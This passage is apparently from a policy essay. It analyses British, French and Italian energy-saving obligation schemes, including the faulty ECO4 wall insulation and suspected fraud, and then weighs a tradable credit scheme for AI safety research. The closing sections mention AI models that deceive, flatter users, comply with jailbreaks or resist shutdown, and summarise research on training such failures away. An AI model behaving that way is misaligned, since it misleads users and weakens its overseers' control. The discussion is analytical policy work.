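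The department's stronger defence is the results of two schemes the government funds directly, the Home Upgrade Grant and the Social Housing Decarbonisation Fund. Comparable audits of these schemes found major faults in 12% of external wall insulation and 10% of internal wall insulation. Both schemes use the same standards and quality system as ECO4, so the standards alone can't explain the failures under ECO4. But the grants go to councils and housing associations, which have their own reasons to check the work, and DESNZ had appointed an agent to oversee delivery, as it had not for ECO4. The audits covered only 188 wall installations, but the gap is still too large for chance to account for it. Differences between the installers or the buildings might.

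### The chain of checking

Every project had to meet PAS 2030, a standard for fitting each measure, and PAS 2035, a standard for how the work suited the whole house. An assessor rated the home's energy efficiency before and after the work. A retrofit coordinator planned the project and sent the documents to TrustMark, a non-profit company that runs the government-endorsed quality scheme. The supplier then reported the finished work to Ofgem. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), another non-profit company, checked the certification bodies.

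| Organisation | Who paid it | What it saw | What it could do about bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supplier | Households, through energy bills | Evidence that the home was eligible and the installer registered | Add its own checks or sue the installer |
| Installer | The supplier, sometimes through intermediaries | The wall itself | Do the job properly or repair it |
| Retrofit coordinator | Often the installer | Plans, photographs and forms; site visits became compulsory only in March 2025 | Refuse to approve the project |
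| Certification body | Unclear for routine audits; some charged installers for checking repairs | 3% to 7% of an installer's external wall jobs and 4% to 10% of internal ones | Require repairs or suspend the installer's certificate |
| UKAS | Unclear | The certification bodies' procedures and records | Withdraw a certification body's accreditation |
| TrustMark | Fee of £45 for each installation registered | More than 30 forms per project and a sample of homes | Require repairs or have the installer's registration suspended |
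| Ofgem | Ran the schemes for DESNZ | Suppliers' reports, but not the quality of the work | Refuse to count an installation |
| DESNZ | Taxpayers | Little formal reporting on audit results | Change the rules or ask the other bodies to act |

Nobody whom the National Audit Office interviewed could fully explain how this system was meant to work.

### Why the paperwork passed

The coordinator was supposed to check the installer's work, but often worked for the installer or depended on it for contracts. Until March 2025, a coordinator could also approve a project without seeing the house. A photograph of a finished wall doesn't show whether rain can get behind the boards. The score was calculated rather than metered, so it didn't reveal the problem either.

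Certification bodies visited homes, and UKAS confirmed they carried out as many audits as their standard required. But an installer with a bad record could reduce its inspections by moving to another certification body, spreading its work among several, or reporting fewer jobs than it had completed. UKAS later found that the certification bodies' records listed fewer installations than TrustMark's.

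An installer could therefore profit from bad work even if it repaired every fault that inspectors found. Suppose an installer insulates the external walls of 200 homes and saves £2,000 per home (an invented figure) by working carelessly, or £400,000 in total. At the lowest inspection rate, certification bodies check six of the homes. Repairing all six at £18,000 each, the top of the normal range, costs £108,000. At the highest rate, they check 14 and the repairs cost £252,000, which is still less than the installer saved.

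TrustMark held documents on every project but lacked the means to analyse them. Its £45 fee was about 1% of the average cost of a measure, and it said this did not pay for enough trained auditors. The number of ECO4 installations rose from 88,505 in the first year to 308,889 in the third, but TrustMark's tools for spotting patterns in its data were not fully working until late 2024. In October 2024 it told DESNZ that much of the external wall insulation did not meet the standard. Two years earlier, DESNZ had listed the risk that TrustMark would not carry out its checks properly and rated it "very unlikely".

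Suppliers had more money and could have inspected the walls themselves, but the rules required them only to check that the installer was registered with TrustMark. Ofgem judged suppliers on the bill savings it approved, and better work earned the same score, so a supplier that wanted to meet its target cheaply had no reason to pay for it.

A supplier could even lose money by looking for faults after paying. If it reported a false claim and Ofgem refused to count the savings, it might have to pay for another project to replace them. A supplier that didn't look ran little risk, because by June 2025 Ofgem had rejected only 6,868 installations, less than 1% of the number completed by March. Some suppliers added their own checks after the scandal broke.

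The target also required suppliers to insulate at least 90,000 solid walls between them. Some companies and organisations that DESNZ consulted thought this minimum was too high and encouraged poor work.

### Suspected fraud

TrustMark had raised a separate concern in April 2024 that some businesses were falsifying details of buildings to claim more money. In November Ofgem used TrustMark's data to estimate that businesses had made false claims for 5,600 to 16,500 homes, worth £56 million to £165 million, or 1.3% to 3.9% of the £4.2 billion spent. Both totals come to £10,000 a home, so Ofgem seems to have multiplied the number of homes by a flat amount.

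The estimate leaves out other suspected frauds, such as claims for households that didn't qualify. The National Audit Office reports that DESNZ and Ofgem lack good enough data to estimate the total and don't know how many of the suspect projects also involved poor work. DESNZ had told Ofgem to keep processing claims unless it had very clear evidence of fraud in more than 2% of installations.

By late 2025 Ofgem had identified 1.75% of the scheme's value as fraudulent and rejected installations worth £6.7 million. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, concluded that the true level must be higher because so much of the work was faulty, according to conclusions reproduced by IHBC, a professional body for building conservation. As in France, faulty work alone is weak evidence of fraud. The committee's better argument is that no organisation was responsible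 for looking for fraud, so the amount detected is a poor guide to the total.

A criminal investigation announced in April 2026 concerns a cruder method, more like the invented projects in Italy. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO launch appeal into suspected home heating & insulation fraud*, three companies allegedly claimed at least £44 million from energy suppliers for jobs on which they did little or no work. Investigators arrested four people, but no court has tested the allegations.

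### Repairs and who pays for them

In January 2025, certification bodies suspended 38 installers. The committee was told that these installers had done 81% of external wall insulation. By September, 21 of them were working on government schemes again, having repaired the faults found in an early round of audits, before anyone knew how widespread the problem was.

By mid-September 2025 installers had fully repaired 2,934 homes, 1,901 with external insulation and 1,033 with internal. That was 47% of the homes in which audits had found major faults, but less than 10% of all the homes thought to have them. Auditors had found an immediate danger in 293 externally insulated homes, and installers had removed it from 165 of them. DESNZ had asked them to do this within 24 hours, but they did not have to prove how long they took.

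The original installer must pay for repairs. If it has gone out of business, a 25-year guarantee should cover up to £20,000. TrustMark expects most repairs to cost between £5,000 and £18,000 for external insulation and between £250 and £6,000 for internal, if installers do them before serious damage occurs. DESNZ has no estimate of the total. Applying these ranges to about 22,800 homes with external insulation and 10,900 with internal gives between £117 million and £476 million, excluding the cost of repairing any damage.

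Some households face much larger bills. The Independent's *Thousands of homeowners left in limbo over botched energy scheme* describes a woman in East Sussex who needs more than £40,000 of work and whose installer is in administration. In the worst case known to TrustMark, damp and rot pushed the cost above £250,000. Ministers have promised that no household will have to pay, but the committee found no credible plan for cases that the guarantees don't cover. It also doubted that installers and guarantee providers could afford so many claims. TrustMark warned that some directors might close their companies and start new ones to escape the cost.

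DESNZ now offers a free audit to every household that received external insulation under the two schemes. In November 2025 TrustMark expected to finish these audits by about February 2027. Households with internal insulation have to call a helpline, and TrustMark then decides whether to offer them an audit. The committee feared that this process would miss homes with faulty insulation. *PAC report on energy efficiency installations* (Brearley, 2026), a June 2026 letter from the head of the department, describes door-to-door visits and meetings at places of worship to find people who had not responded. The letter gives no newer count of repairs.

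### The end of the obligation

The government announced in its November 2025 budget that no new supplier obligation would follow ECO4. GBIS closed on 31 March 2026 as planned. DESNZ's *Extending the ECO4 end date* (2026) gives suppliers nine more months, until 31 December 2026, to meet their existing ECO4 targets, and gives installers more time for repairs. Many who supported an extension also wanted a higher target, but the government refused. Suppliers can't carry a surplus forward because there will be no later obligation to count it towards.

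In January 2026, when an installer could still appoint its own coordinator, the committee had recommended that DESNZ allow no more wall insulation unless someone independent and competent checked every project. Brearley replied that new wall installations under the two schemes had virtually stopped, and that the auditors now visiting homes were independent of the original installers.

Ending the scheme left open how suppliers would recover what they had spent beyond the government's forecast. Ofgem would normally consult on raising the energy price cap to cover the difference. DESNZ's *Amending the ECO4 Order to allow cost recovery via grant funding* (2026) sets out a rule change that would give the government the option of paying suppliers directly instead. The fuel-poverty charity NEA opposed this in its *Response to Amending the ECO4 order 2026 consultation*, blaming most of the overspending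 on suppliers' inefficient pricing.

Public grants will replace the obligation. The government added £1.5 billion for low-income households to its Warm Homes Plan, bringing its total to just under £15 billion. It also plans a new Warm Homes Agency and a simpler system of consumer protection. The low failure rate in the earlier grant schemes gives some reason to expect better work, if councils and landlords have the staff to check it. But Collins-Daniel (2026) warned in *Warm Homes Plan*, a September article for the charity Centre for Sustainable Energy, that the plan still lacked clear funding, timescales and delivery routes.

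## What trading added: evidence from the three countries

Britain reported the cheapest energy savings of the three countries in the schemes' early years, and its suppliers hardly traded. It also had millions of cavity walls that were cheap to fill, so the comparison is poor evidence about the effect of trading. An obligation may save energy at a reasonable cost whether or not companies can trade, and most published studies evaluate only the obligation.

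### A subsidy paid for through energy prices

Giraudet and Finon report in their 2014 review that most economic models of these schemes treat the obligation as a subsidy for efficiency combined with a tax on energy. An energy company pays part of the price of a boiler or insulation, then raises its energy prices to recover the money. In theory, this saves energy more cheaply than a subsidy alone, because the higher energy price discourages people from running their efficient boilers for longer. A pure energy tax would be cheaper still, since it also rewards people for turning the heating down, but it would raise energy prices more and be harder to get through a parliament.

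In one such model, calibrated on the French economy, energy prices rise by 1.8% and the price of efficient goods falls by 4% for a 2% fall in energy use, according to Giraudet and Finon's 2010 paper.

When suppliers pass on the cost of subsidies, every customer pays a higher price, but only those who have work done receive the subsidy. British suppliers spent an estimated 9.70 euros per customer per year between 2005 and 2008, which would have added 1–2% to the average fuel bill if they passed it all on. French electricity and gas suppliers had no direct way to recover the cost because their tariffs were regulated. They mostly offered advice and steered customers towards equipment that qualified for a state tax credit. French heating-oil suppliers, who could set their own prices, paid subsidies as British suppliers did.

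Trading plays almost no part in this analysis, because most of the models treat all the energy companies as one representative company and so leave out trades between them.

### Benefits and costs

The 2014 review brought together one cost-benefit study from each country. The benefits in this table leave out carbon dioxide.

| | Britain, 2005–2008 | France, 2006–2009 | Italy, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
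| Total cost (million euros) | 1,758 | 2,019 | 3,981 |
| Share paid by obliged parties | 73% | 10% | Unknown |
| Energy saved (TWh) | 192 | 54 | 97 |
| Value of energy saved (million euros) | 13,020 | 4,320 | 12,378 |
| Benefit per euro spent | 7.41 | 2.14 | 3.11 |
| Cost per kWh saved (euro cents) | 0.91 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

All three schemes have good ratios, but the ratios are a poor way to rank them. Each kilowatt-hour saved was worth 6.8 cents in Britain and 12.8 in Italy. At the British value, the Italian ratio would fall to about 1.7. Italian savings were probably worth more because they were mostly electricity, which made up 78% of the total from 2005 to 2007, according to Rezessy and Bertoldi's *Energy Supplier Obligations and White Certificate Schemes*. In France, other parties paid 1,305 million euros of the cost, chiefly the government through its tax credit. If most of the boilers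 would have been sold with the tax credit alone, the obligation caused few of those sales.

All three studies rely on deemed savings, but the benefits would still cover the costs if actual savings per job were as low as 14% of the credited amount in Britain, 32% in Italy and 47% in France. Work that would have happened anyway is a separate problem, since it mostly drops out of both the costs and the benefits. The French customers whose bills GDF Suez compared saved between 15% and 64% of the credited amount, so the French scheme may not have paid for itself.

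The British result has much more room for error. Lees's original estimate took 20% off the savings for work that would have happened anyway and 15% for extra warmth, but Giraudet and Finon left out these deductions to match the other two studies. If both are taken off the benefits and nothing is taken off the costs, the ratio of benefits to costs is still about 5. The British energy department later compared gas use in insulated homes with gas use in a control group and found that cavity wall insulation saved less than expected, though probably more than a seventh of the expected amount.

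Rosenow and Bayer (2017), in *Costs and Benefits of Energy Efficiency Obligations*, covered five countries and somewhat later years. They counted what the energy companies spent and compared it with the retail price of energy.

| Country | Company cost (cents per lifetime kWh) | Retail price (cents per kWh) | Public administration (share of company cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2008–2012 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.2% |
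| Denmark, 2015 | 0.5 | 13 | 0.3% |
| France, 2011–2013 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.4% |
| Italy, 2014 | 0.7 | 9 | 1.4% |
| Austria, 2015 | 0.5 | 8 | Not available |

The costs look very small next to the prices, but they depend on several assumptions. The Italian figure is based on an estimate of 80 euros per toe. For Austria, Rosenow and Bayer took prices from trading platforms and assumed that measures last 10 years in industry and 15 in homes. They did not adjust the savings each country reported, although countries discount differently and make different allowances for work that would have happened anyway. According to Denmark's own action plan, as many as 80% of measures in buildings could have happened anyway.

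Company costs also leave out what households and taxpayers pay. Rosenow and Bayer estimate that the full cost is two to three times the company cost, and at most 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. For France they cite a multiple of only 1.4, whereas the figures in Giraudet and Finon's review give almost ten for 2006–2009. If actual savings were a third of those reported, a full cost of 3.3 cents would rise to about 10 cents, the British retail price. American schemes cost their companies about 2 cents on average, and Rosenow and Bayer name stricter evaluation of actual savings as one likely reason for the higher cost. They also note that the American figures cover only electricity and that some states were making much deeper savings.

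The French audit court's 2024 estimate of the scheme's actual savings raises the French cost to about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour cumac, over five times the 0.4 cents of 2011–2013. Certificate prices had nearly doubled, and the rest of the increase comes from the court's lower estimate of savings. The new cost is still well below the retail price of energy, but it excludes the household's share. Obligations probably do save energy for less than it costs to buy when the work is as cheap as filling a cavity wall, but the case is much weaker for French renovation in general.

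### Who traded with whom

In the first years, trade accounted for 75% of certificates in Italy and 4% in France, and was negligible in Britain. In Italy, it was mainly distributors buying from ESCos. Some of those ESCos were small subsidiaries that distributors had set up to hand out discount coupons for lamps, so part of this trade only moved certificates within a corporate group. Obliged parties seldom traded with one another in any of the three countries.

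ESCos still dominate the selling side in Italy, where they filed more than 80% of projects and savings claims in 2025, according to GSE. The French figure is out of date. The Ministère de la Transition écologique (2026) now publishes monthly prices, volumes and transaction counts for forward sales, which suggests the market is no longer as thin as it was in 2009.

Giraudet and Finon think the main reason for the difference is who owes the savings. Italian distributors have little contact with the people who use the energy, so they buy certificates. French and British suppliers can pay for insulation as a way to keep their customers. *Market behaviour and the to-trade-or-not-to-trade dilemma in 'Tradable White Certificate' schemes* (2008) likewise found that suppliers in both countries preferred not to trade. A supplier that sells to a rival may also give away information about its costs.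 France let outsiders earn and sell certificates, yet its trading still looked much more like Britain's than Italy's, which supports Giraudet and Finon's explanation. But Italy also had an exchange, and with only three countries we can't confidently separate its effect from the effect of who owes the savings.

Buying from an ESCo is closer to subcontracting than to the textbook trade between two obliged companies. British suppliers got much the same service by contracting with installers, without certificates. With certificates, though, an ESCo can start a project before it has a buyer, and it bears the loss if the authorities refuse the project. This probably brought in factory projects that Italian distributors would never have found. None of these studies estimates what the same savings would have cost without trade, so the size of the gain is unknown.

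The evidence is clearer on who received the gain. From 2005 to 2008, Italian distributors paid about 60 euros for a certificate and recovered 100 euros from energy bills. A distributor that needed 100,000 certificates therefore made 4 million euros, and its customers paid as much as if every certificate had cost 100 euros. In the later price rise, the owners of existing projects gained instead. A buyer that negotiates separate contracts can pay each seller an amount closer to that seller's costs. On an exchange, the last and most expensive certificate tends to set the price for all of them, so trading can raise energy bills even while it makes the work cheaper.

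### When trade should pay

Companies gain from trade only if their costs differ. Large suppliers serve similar mixes of homes, so their costs may differ little. If one supplier pays 50 euros for a unit of savings and another pays 52, moving all of the second supplier's work to the first cuts their combined cost by only 2%.

Trading has its own costs. Italy spent the equivalent of 1.4% of company costs on public administration, while France spent 0.4%, and Rosenow and Bayer suggest that trading explains the difference. It may not explain all of it, since Italian officials also had to assess individual metering plans. On Italian company costs of 700 million euros a year, the difference is 7 million euros. That would cancel half of the gain if trading saved 2% of company costs, but it would be small compared with the gain if one company's costs were double another's.

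Besides the cost of a sale, studies of "transaction costs" often count the costs of finding customers, signing contracts and proving the savings, which companies must do even if they never trade. For British suppliers, these indirect costs were 18% of what they spent on the energy-saving measures. French suppliers spent 136 million euros on indirect costs and 74 million on the measures. Rezessy and Bertoldi suggest that trading could reduce such costs for a company that knows little about energy efficiency, because it can buy from one that knows more.

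They also suspect that British suppliers had something to gain from trading. The suppliers used quite different mixes of measures, and installers complained that the way suppliers met their targets kept installers from insulating whole neighbourhoods at a time, which would have been cheaper. Certificates might have helped with this, but a joint contract might have helped too.

The target also has to be demanding, and the early targets were not. British suppliers exceeded their target by 44% in the phase that ended in 2008, and French suppliers exceeded their first by more than 20%. In June 2008 Italy had more than twice as many certificates in circulation as its 2007 target required, and a company with a surplus has no need to buy. Rezessy and Bertoldi cite modelling by Perrels for Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands and the UK, in which a target had to reach about 60% of the estimated potential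 for savings before a positive certificate price was reasonably certain. Perrels assumed that everyone behaves rationally, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

France may now have passed it. Colombus Consulting (2024), in a study for the electricity industry, estimated the remaining technical potential of 50 types of job at 8,062 TWh cumac and judged only a third of that economically accessible. The planned obligation for 2026 to 2030 is 5,250 TWh cumac, or 65% of the technical potential. Bonuses, funding programmes and other types of job will supply some of the certificates, so meeting the obligation will take less than 65% of that potential. Still, French companies have far more reason to trade than they did in 2009.

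### One loft under two sets of rules

Trade also requires the seller's unit to be worth the same as the buyer's. The law ensures this within a country, at least on paper, but nothing ensures it between countries. Rezessy and Bertoldi saw the differences in design between national schemes as a major obstacle to a European certificate market. Another was that benefits such as warmer homes are local, so French customers would have little reason to pay for them in Italy.

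Under French rules, insulating 100 square metres of loft in a gas-heated house earns a credit of about 140 MWh cumac over 30 years, according to CLER (2025). At the French discount rate of 4%, with the first year undiscounted, that implies a saving of 7.78 MWh a year. If Italian officials had accepted the same yearly saving, it would have been 0.669 toe, at 11.63 MWh per toe and ignoring any energy lost in delivering the gas.

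Italy's early rules credited insulation for eight years without discounting, so the job earns 0.669 × 8 ≈ 5.36 certificates. The later tau coefficient also credited the remaining 22 years. With the formula given earlier and a 2% yearly decline, tau is 2.91 and the job earns 15.6 certificates.

| Rules | Credit | The same credit in MWh |
|---|---|---|
| France, without bonus | 140 MWh cumac | 140 |
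| Italy, before tau | 5.36 certificates | 62 |
| Italy, with tau | 15.6 certificates | 181 |

The same job earns from 62 to 181 MWh, even though the yearly saving is the same in every row. In practice the yearly saving would differ too, because the two countries' sheets could use different baselines. An Italian distributor would also have had to combine at least 38 such lofts in one application to reach the early minimum of 25 toe a year.

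A fixed exchange rate would not solve the problem, because the right rate depends on the job. On these figures, one early Italian certificate is worth 26.1 MWh cumac for the loft, but only 19.6 for a heating control that saves 1 MWh of gas a year for ten years. The control's rate is lower because Italy credited only five of the ten years, while France credits all ten, with later years discounted. If the two governments had agreed on a rate of 23, the loft would have earned 140 MWh cumac in France but the equivalent of 123 in Italy, while the control would have earned 8.4 in France and 9.9 in Italy. Companies would have insulated lofts in France and fitted controls in Italy, and the two jobs together would have earned more credit than either country alone would have given them, without saving any more energy.

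## Certifying that different firms' AI safety research is equivalent

Under a credit scheme for AI safety research, a developer that did more than the required minimum could sell the surplus as credits to one that did less. A search in October 2026 found no published proposal for such a scheme. The closest was *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), but its market would reward developers for efficient AI systems, not for safety research.

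Minimum commitments to safety, without trading, have had more support. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested that leading labs agree to commit a percentage of their profits or research hours to safety. Gan (2026) mentions two other examples in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, and Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

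The most detailed proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It would require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for published safety research or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. Donating lets someone else do the research, but it creates no credits that a rival could sell. For comparison, *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, in The Indian Express, gives figures that Anthropic released for one sample week in July 2026.

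| Source of the figure | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budget |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% over four years | Compute secured by that date |
| AI Futures Project | 25%, after starting at about 5% | All compute |
| Anthropic, actual use in one week | 6% | Compute for AI research and development |

The percentages aren't comparable, because each is a share of a different total. In the same week, Anthropic's safety work used 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development.

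### What trading could add

Trade would let labs specialise. One lab may already have a team that studies why models deceive people, while another would have to recruit one. As with energy savings, the gain from trade depends on how much the labs' costs differ.

The better argument for trade is that outside research groups, such as university teams and nonprofits, could sell credits and so have an income that didn't depend on one lab's goodwill. They could also start work before they had a buyer, as Italian ESCos do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives an economic reason to want this. Safety research has high upfront costs and its benefits spread to other firms, so companies probably do too little of it. A credit would pay researchers for some of the benefit that others receive.

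Trade between labs looks less attractive. A lab that buys credits from a rival gives it money that it can spend on building stronger models. British and French energy suppliers seldom bought from each other, even though they had less at stake. A lab that bought all its credits might also have no staff who could apply the research to its own models.

There might also be no credits to buy at first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If safety took 6% of that, it took about 4% of the total. With a 25% minimum, Anthropic would need to do about six times as much safety research before it had any surplus to sell. One week of data is thin evidence, but the other labs would have to be very different for a market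 to open with many sellers.

### What counts as safety research

A certifier would first need to define AI safety research. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), a proposal for a US tax credit, uses a broad definition that includes alignment, transparency and robustness, but also data privacy, fairness, governance and research on how people and AI systems work together. All are worthwhile, but under such a definition a lab could fill its quota with privacy work that its customers already demanded and do nothing about models that resist shutdown.

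Italian companies likewise relied on cheap lamps at first, but lamps at least save energy, as new furnaces do. If a lab does fairness research instead of research on deception, correcting the credits later can't turn that work into research on deception.

Safety research can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce, because understanding a model better may help its developer build a stronger one. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and expects companies to know far more than the regulator about which is which. It therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of everything they count as safety research. A lab that counted capability research under this rule would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors.

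Requiring publication can substitute for a definition, but it would discourage some of the most useful work. A lab won't run an experiment on its production code if publishing the results would reveal how its best model works. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, and would start with a 5% minimum so that little is lost if companies spend it all on capabilities.

Gan's economic model suggests how much this classification matters. In the model, a regulator fixes the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. In one version, the resulting catastrophe risk is at most 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator could achieve. This gap disappears if the regulator knows whether safety work also advances capability, but it doesn't narrow if the regulator knows whether safety research is unproductive. The model's risk figures come from judgements,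 not data, so the ranking of these two kinds of knowledge is more informative than the numbers.

### Choosing a unit

Energy savings can all be measured in the same unit, even when the estimates are poor, but safety research has no natural unit. The certifier would have to choose one, and each option would give firms a different way to earn easy credit for research of little value.

| Unit | What an auditor could check | How a lab could earn cheap credits |
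|---|---|---|
| Money | Invoices and payroll | Book shared costs as safety |
| Staff time | Timesheets and job descriptions | Rename existing jobs |
| Compute | Usage records | Run large experiments that teach little |
| Reviewed results | Acceptance by a journal or conference | Submit many weak papers |
| Measured reduction of a failure | Scores on a test | Choose failures that are easy to fix |

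The credit a firm receives can depend on whether its research is measured in money or time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran AI agents as researchers for about $4 an hour in model fees and paid human researchers $150 an hour. If credits were awarded per dollar spent, an hour of human work would receive as much credit as more than 37 hours of an agent's work, whereas credits awarded per hour would count an hour of either equally.

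Compute is easier to track than either. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and quantify it, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But these methods don't show what an experiment is for. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. An auditor would therefore need unpublished records.

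The date of the research matters too. In Gan's model, knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. A lab that spends a constant 14.8% of its compute on safety cuts the modelled risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If it starts with more than a third of its compute and then tapers off, the risk falls to 51.0%, at the same cost to customers. France handles a similar problem by discounting later energy savings at a fixed 4% a year, but nobody knows the right rate for safety research. If the law let labs postpone part of their obligation, as Italy lets distributors do, late research would earn the same credit as early research.

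Peer-reviewed results sound closer to what the public wants, but peer review is too inconsistent to be the basis for tradable credits. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If credit depended on these decisions, a lab whose paper was rejected would submit it again.

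Counting publications would be worse. One attempt, *safety blogs*, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then had an AI model use their titles to sort them into safety and other topics. Anthropic's safety share fell over time. According to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, this may simply be because its product teams had begun to publish more.

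### Measuring the reduction of a failure

Chen and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a meter reading. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each test they calculated how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score a new training method closed:

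fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% and one that improves from 90% to 95% both close half of the gap to 100%, although the first gains four times as many percentage points. Either improvement could be more valuable, depending on how the model is used and whether the remaining failures are the dangerous ones.

The certifier would also need a rule for combining tests. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the three fractions multiplied together. Under this rule, a method that closes 60% of the gap on each test scores 60%, while one that closes 90%, 90% and 10% scores about 43%. A simple average would rank the second method higher, at about 63%.

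| Method | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 63% | 43% |

The second method earns more credit than the first under the ordinary average, but much less under the geometric mean. The researchers had a good reason to choose the geometric mean, since it rewards methods that improve every test. But a company with money at stake would lobby for whichever formula favoured its own research.

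No formula can convert a reduction in sycophancy into an equivalent reduction in deception. A government could assign weights, as France does with bonus multipliers, but the total would reflect the government's priorities as well as the amount of research.

A regulator can base a deemed energy saving on thousands of similar lofts, but each new AI model differs from the ones before it. Chen and colleagues warn that the tests need adjusting as models improve and tasks become easier. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. With an energy saving, a regulator can at least check whether it lasts by metering for another year.

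### Baselines and a hypothetical trade

ARI's tax proposal uses a developer's spending in the previous year as the baseline. The developer would qualify for a 25% credit only if it spent more than that on the listed research. A developer that spent 100 every year would never qualify, while one that alternated between 50 and 150 would qualify every second year, even though their total spending would be the same.

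Growth causes a bigger problem. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. If safety research had received a constant share of that spending, its budget would have almost quadrupled without any change in the company's priorities. The same problem arises when an Italian factory doubles its output, but engineers can usually relate the factory's energy use to its output. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much safety research a lab of a given size would do without credits.

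If two labs each owe 100 credits, Lab A might do 60 units of research and buy 40 credits from Lab B, which does 140 units but would have done the extra 40 anyway. The register would show 200 credits, but only 160 of them would represent required research, 60 units at A and 100 at B. A's payment for the other 40 would have caused no research.

Even 160 is generous, because a lab that planned to do 140 units would presumably have done the first 100 without a law. The table assumes that A would have done only 30.

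| Case | Lab A | Lab B | Research done | Credits handed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 30 | 140 | 170 | 0 |
| Minimum, no trade | 100 | 140 | 240 | 200 |
| Minimum, with trade | 60 | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| Minimum, with trade, and B does 40 new units | 60 | 180 | 240 | 200 |

The law adds 70 units of research without trade but only 30 with it, unless B uses the payment to do more research. The certifier could not tell the third case from the fourth without knowing B's plans.

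Unlike energy regulators, AI regulators can avoid this problem, because research is an activity that an auditor can count directly, without a baseline. If the government wanted 240 units in total, it could require 120 from each lab and ignore what the labs had planned. A would have to do the work itself or pay B to do more, and the total would be at least 240 however they traded.

So additionality may be a smaller obstacle for research than for energy, provided that the government sets the total high enough. The difficulty is counting the research honestly, because a lab could reach 120 units by relabelling work it already does. And 120 units at one lab would still have to be worth as much as 120 at the other.

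### Counting the same research twice

Energy registers give each certificate a unique number, and France has rules for dividing an energy saving between subsidies that funded the same job. Research would need similar rules for joint work. Chen and colleagues come from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley, and they tested their methods mainly on small models from other developers. A certifier could credit the company that paid, the university or the owners of the improved models, but crediting all of them in full would count the same work more than once.

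Reused research is harder to credit. If five households insulate their lofts, each needs its own materials and saves its own energy. But if five labs adopt one published training method, a certifier who credits measured improvements will issue five sets of credits for one discovery. Crediting only the discovery would avoid that, but then no lab would earn credits for the dull and necessary work of applying it.

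Near-copies are also a problem. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods the agents proposed for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier research. Each method came with its own paper and could pass for a separate piece of research. A credit office would need specialists to judge whether research is new, as patent offices do for inventions.

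### Would automated research flood the market?

Chen and colleagues' agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours on each failure. At $4 per agent-hour, a full run costs $960 in model fees. The run produced roughly 150 scored methods, or about $6.40 per method, plus the cost of the chips that trained the models. A human researcher who spent the eight hours allowed on one idea would cost $1,200. If each documented method earned a credit, agents would supply nearly all the credits and the price of a credit would collapse.

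Some of that cheap research is good. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the 28 human researchers made proposals. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of many noisy attempts. But the agents' improvements also appeared on tests they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to a score of 65% in an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

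Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did much worse when the question was open-ended. They gave agents six days and $3,000 in model fees to answer the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The graders rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

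Both groups of researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so the task probably explains most of the difference. Agents can search through hundreds of ideas when they have a test to compare them, but they did badly when they had to decide what would count as an answer. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and neither paper's topic was chosen to represent safety research. Newer models may also do better.

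A market that credited papers or methods would be oversupplied almost at once. Crediting measured improvement would slow this, because many methods can target the same failure but the total improvement is only what the best one achieves. But that market would pay mostly for work on problems that already have tests. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no test, and that these could become dangerous in stronger models.

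Credits for compute wouldn't get cheaper in the same way, since a lab would have to use a unit of compute to earn each one. But agents would make it easy to use up the quota, because a lab could run thousands of them on minor variations of a known method, keep accurate records, and still learn little.

A large supply of cheap, useful research would be welcome, and the government could respond by raising the minimum. But it would first have to check that the research was useful. Ofgem surveyed buyers to settle the question of unused lamps, but the government couldn't settle this one that way.

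### Who would check the credits

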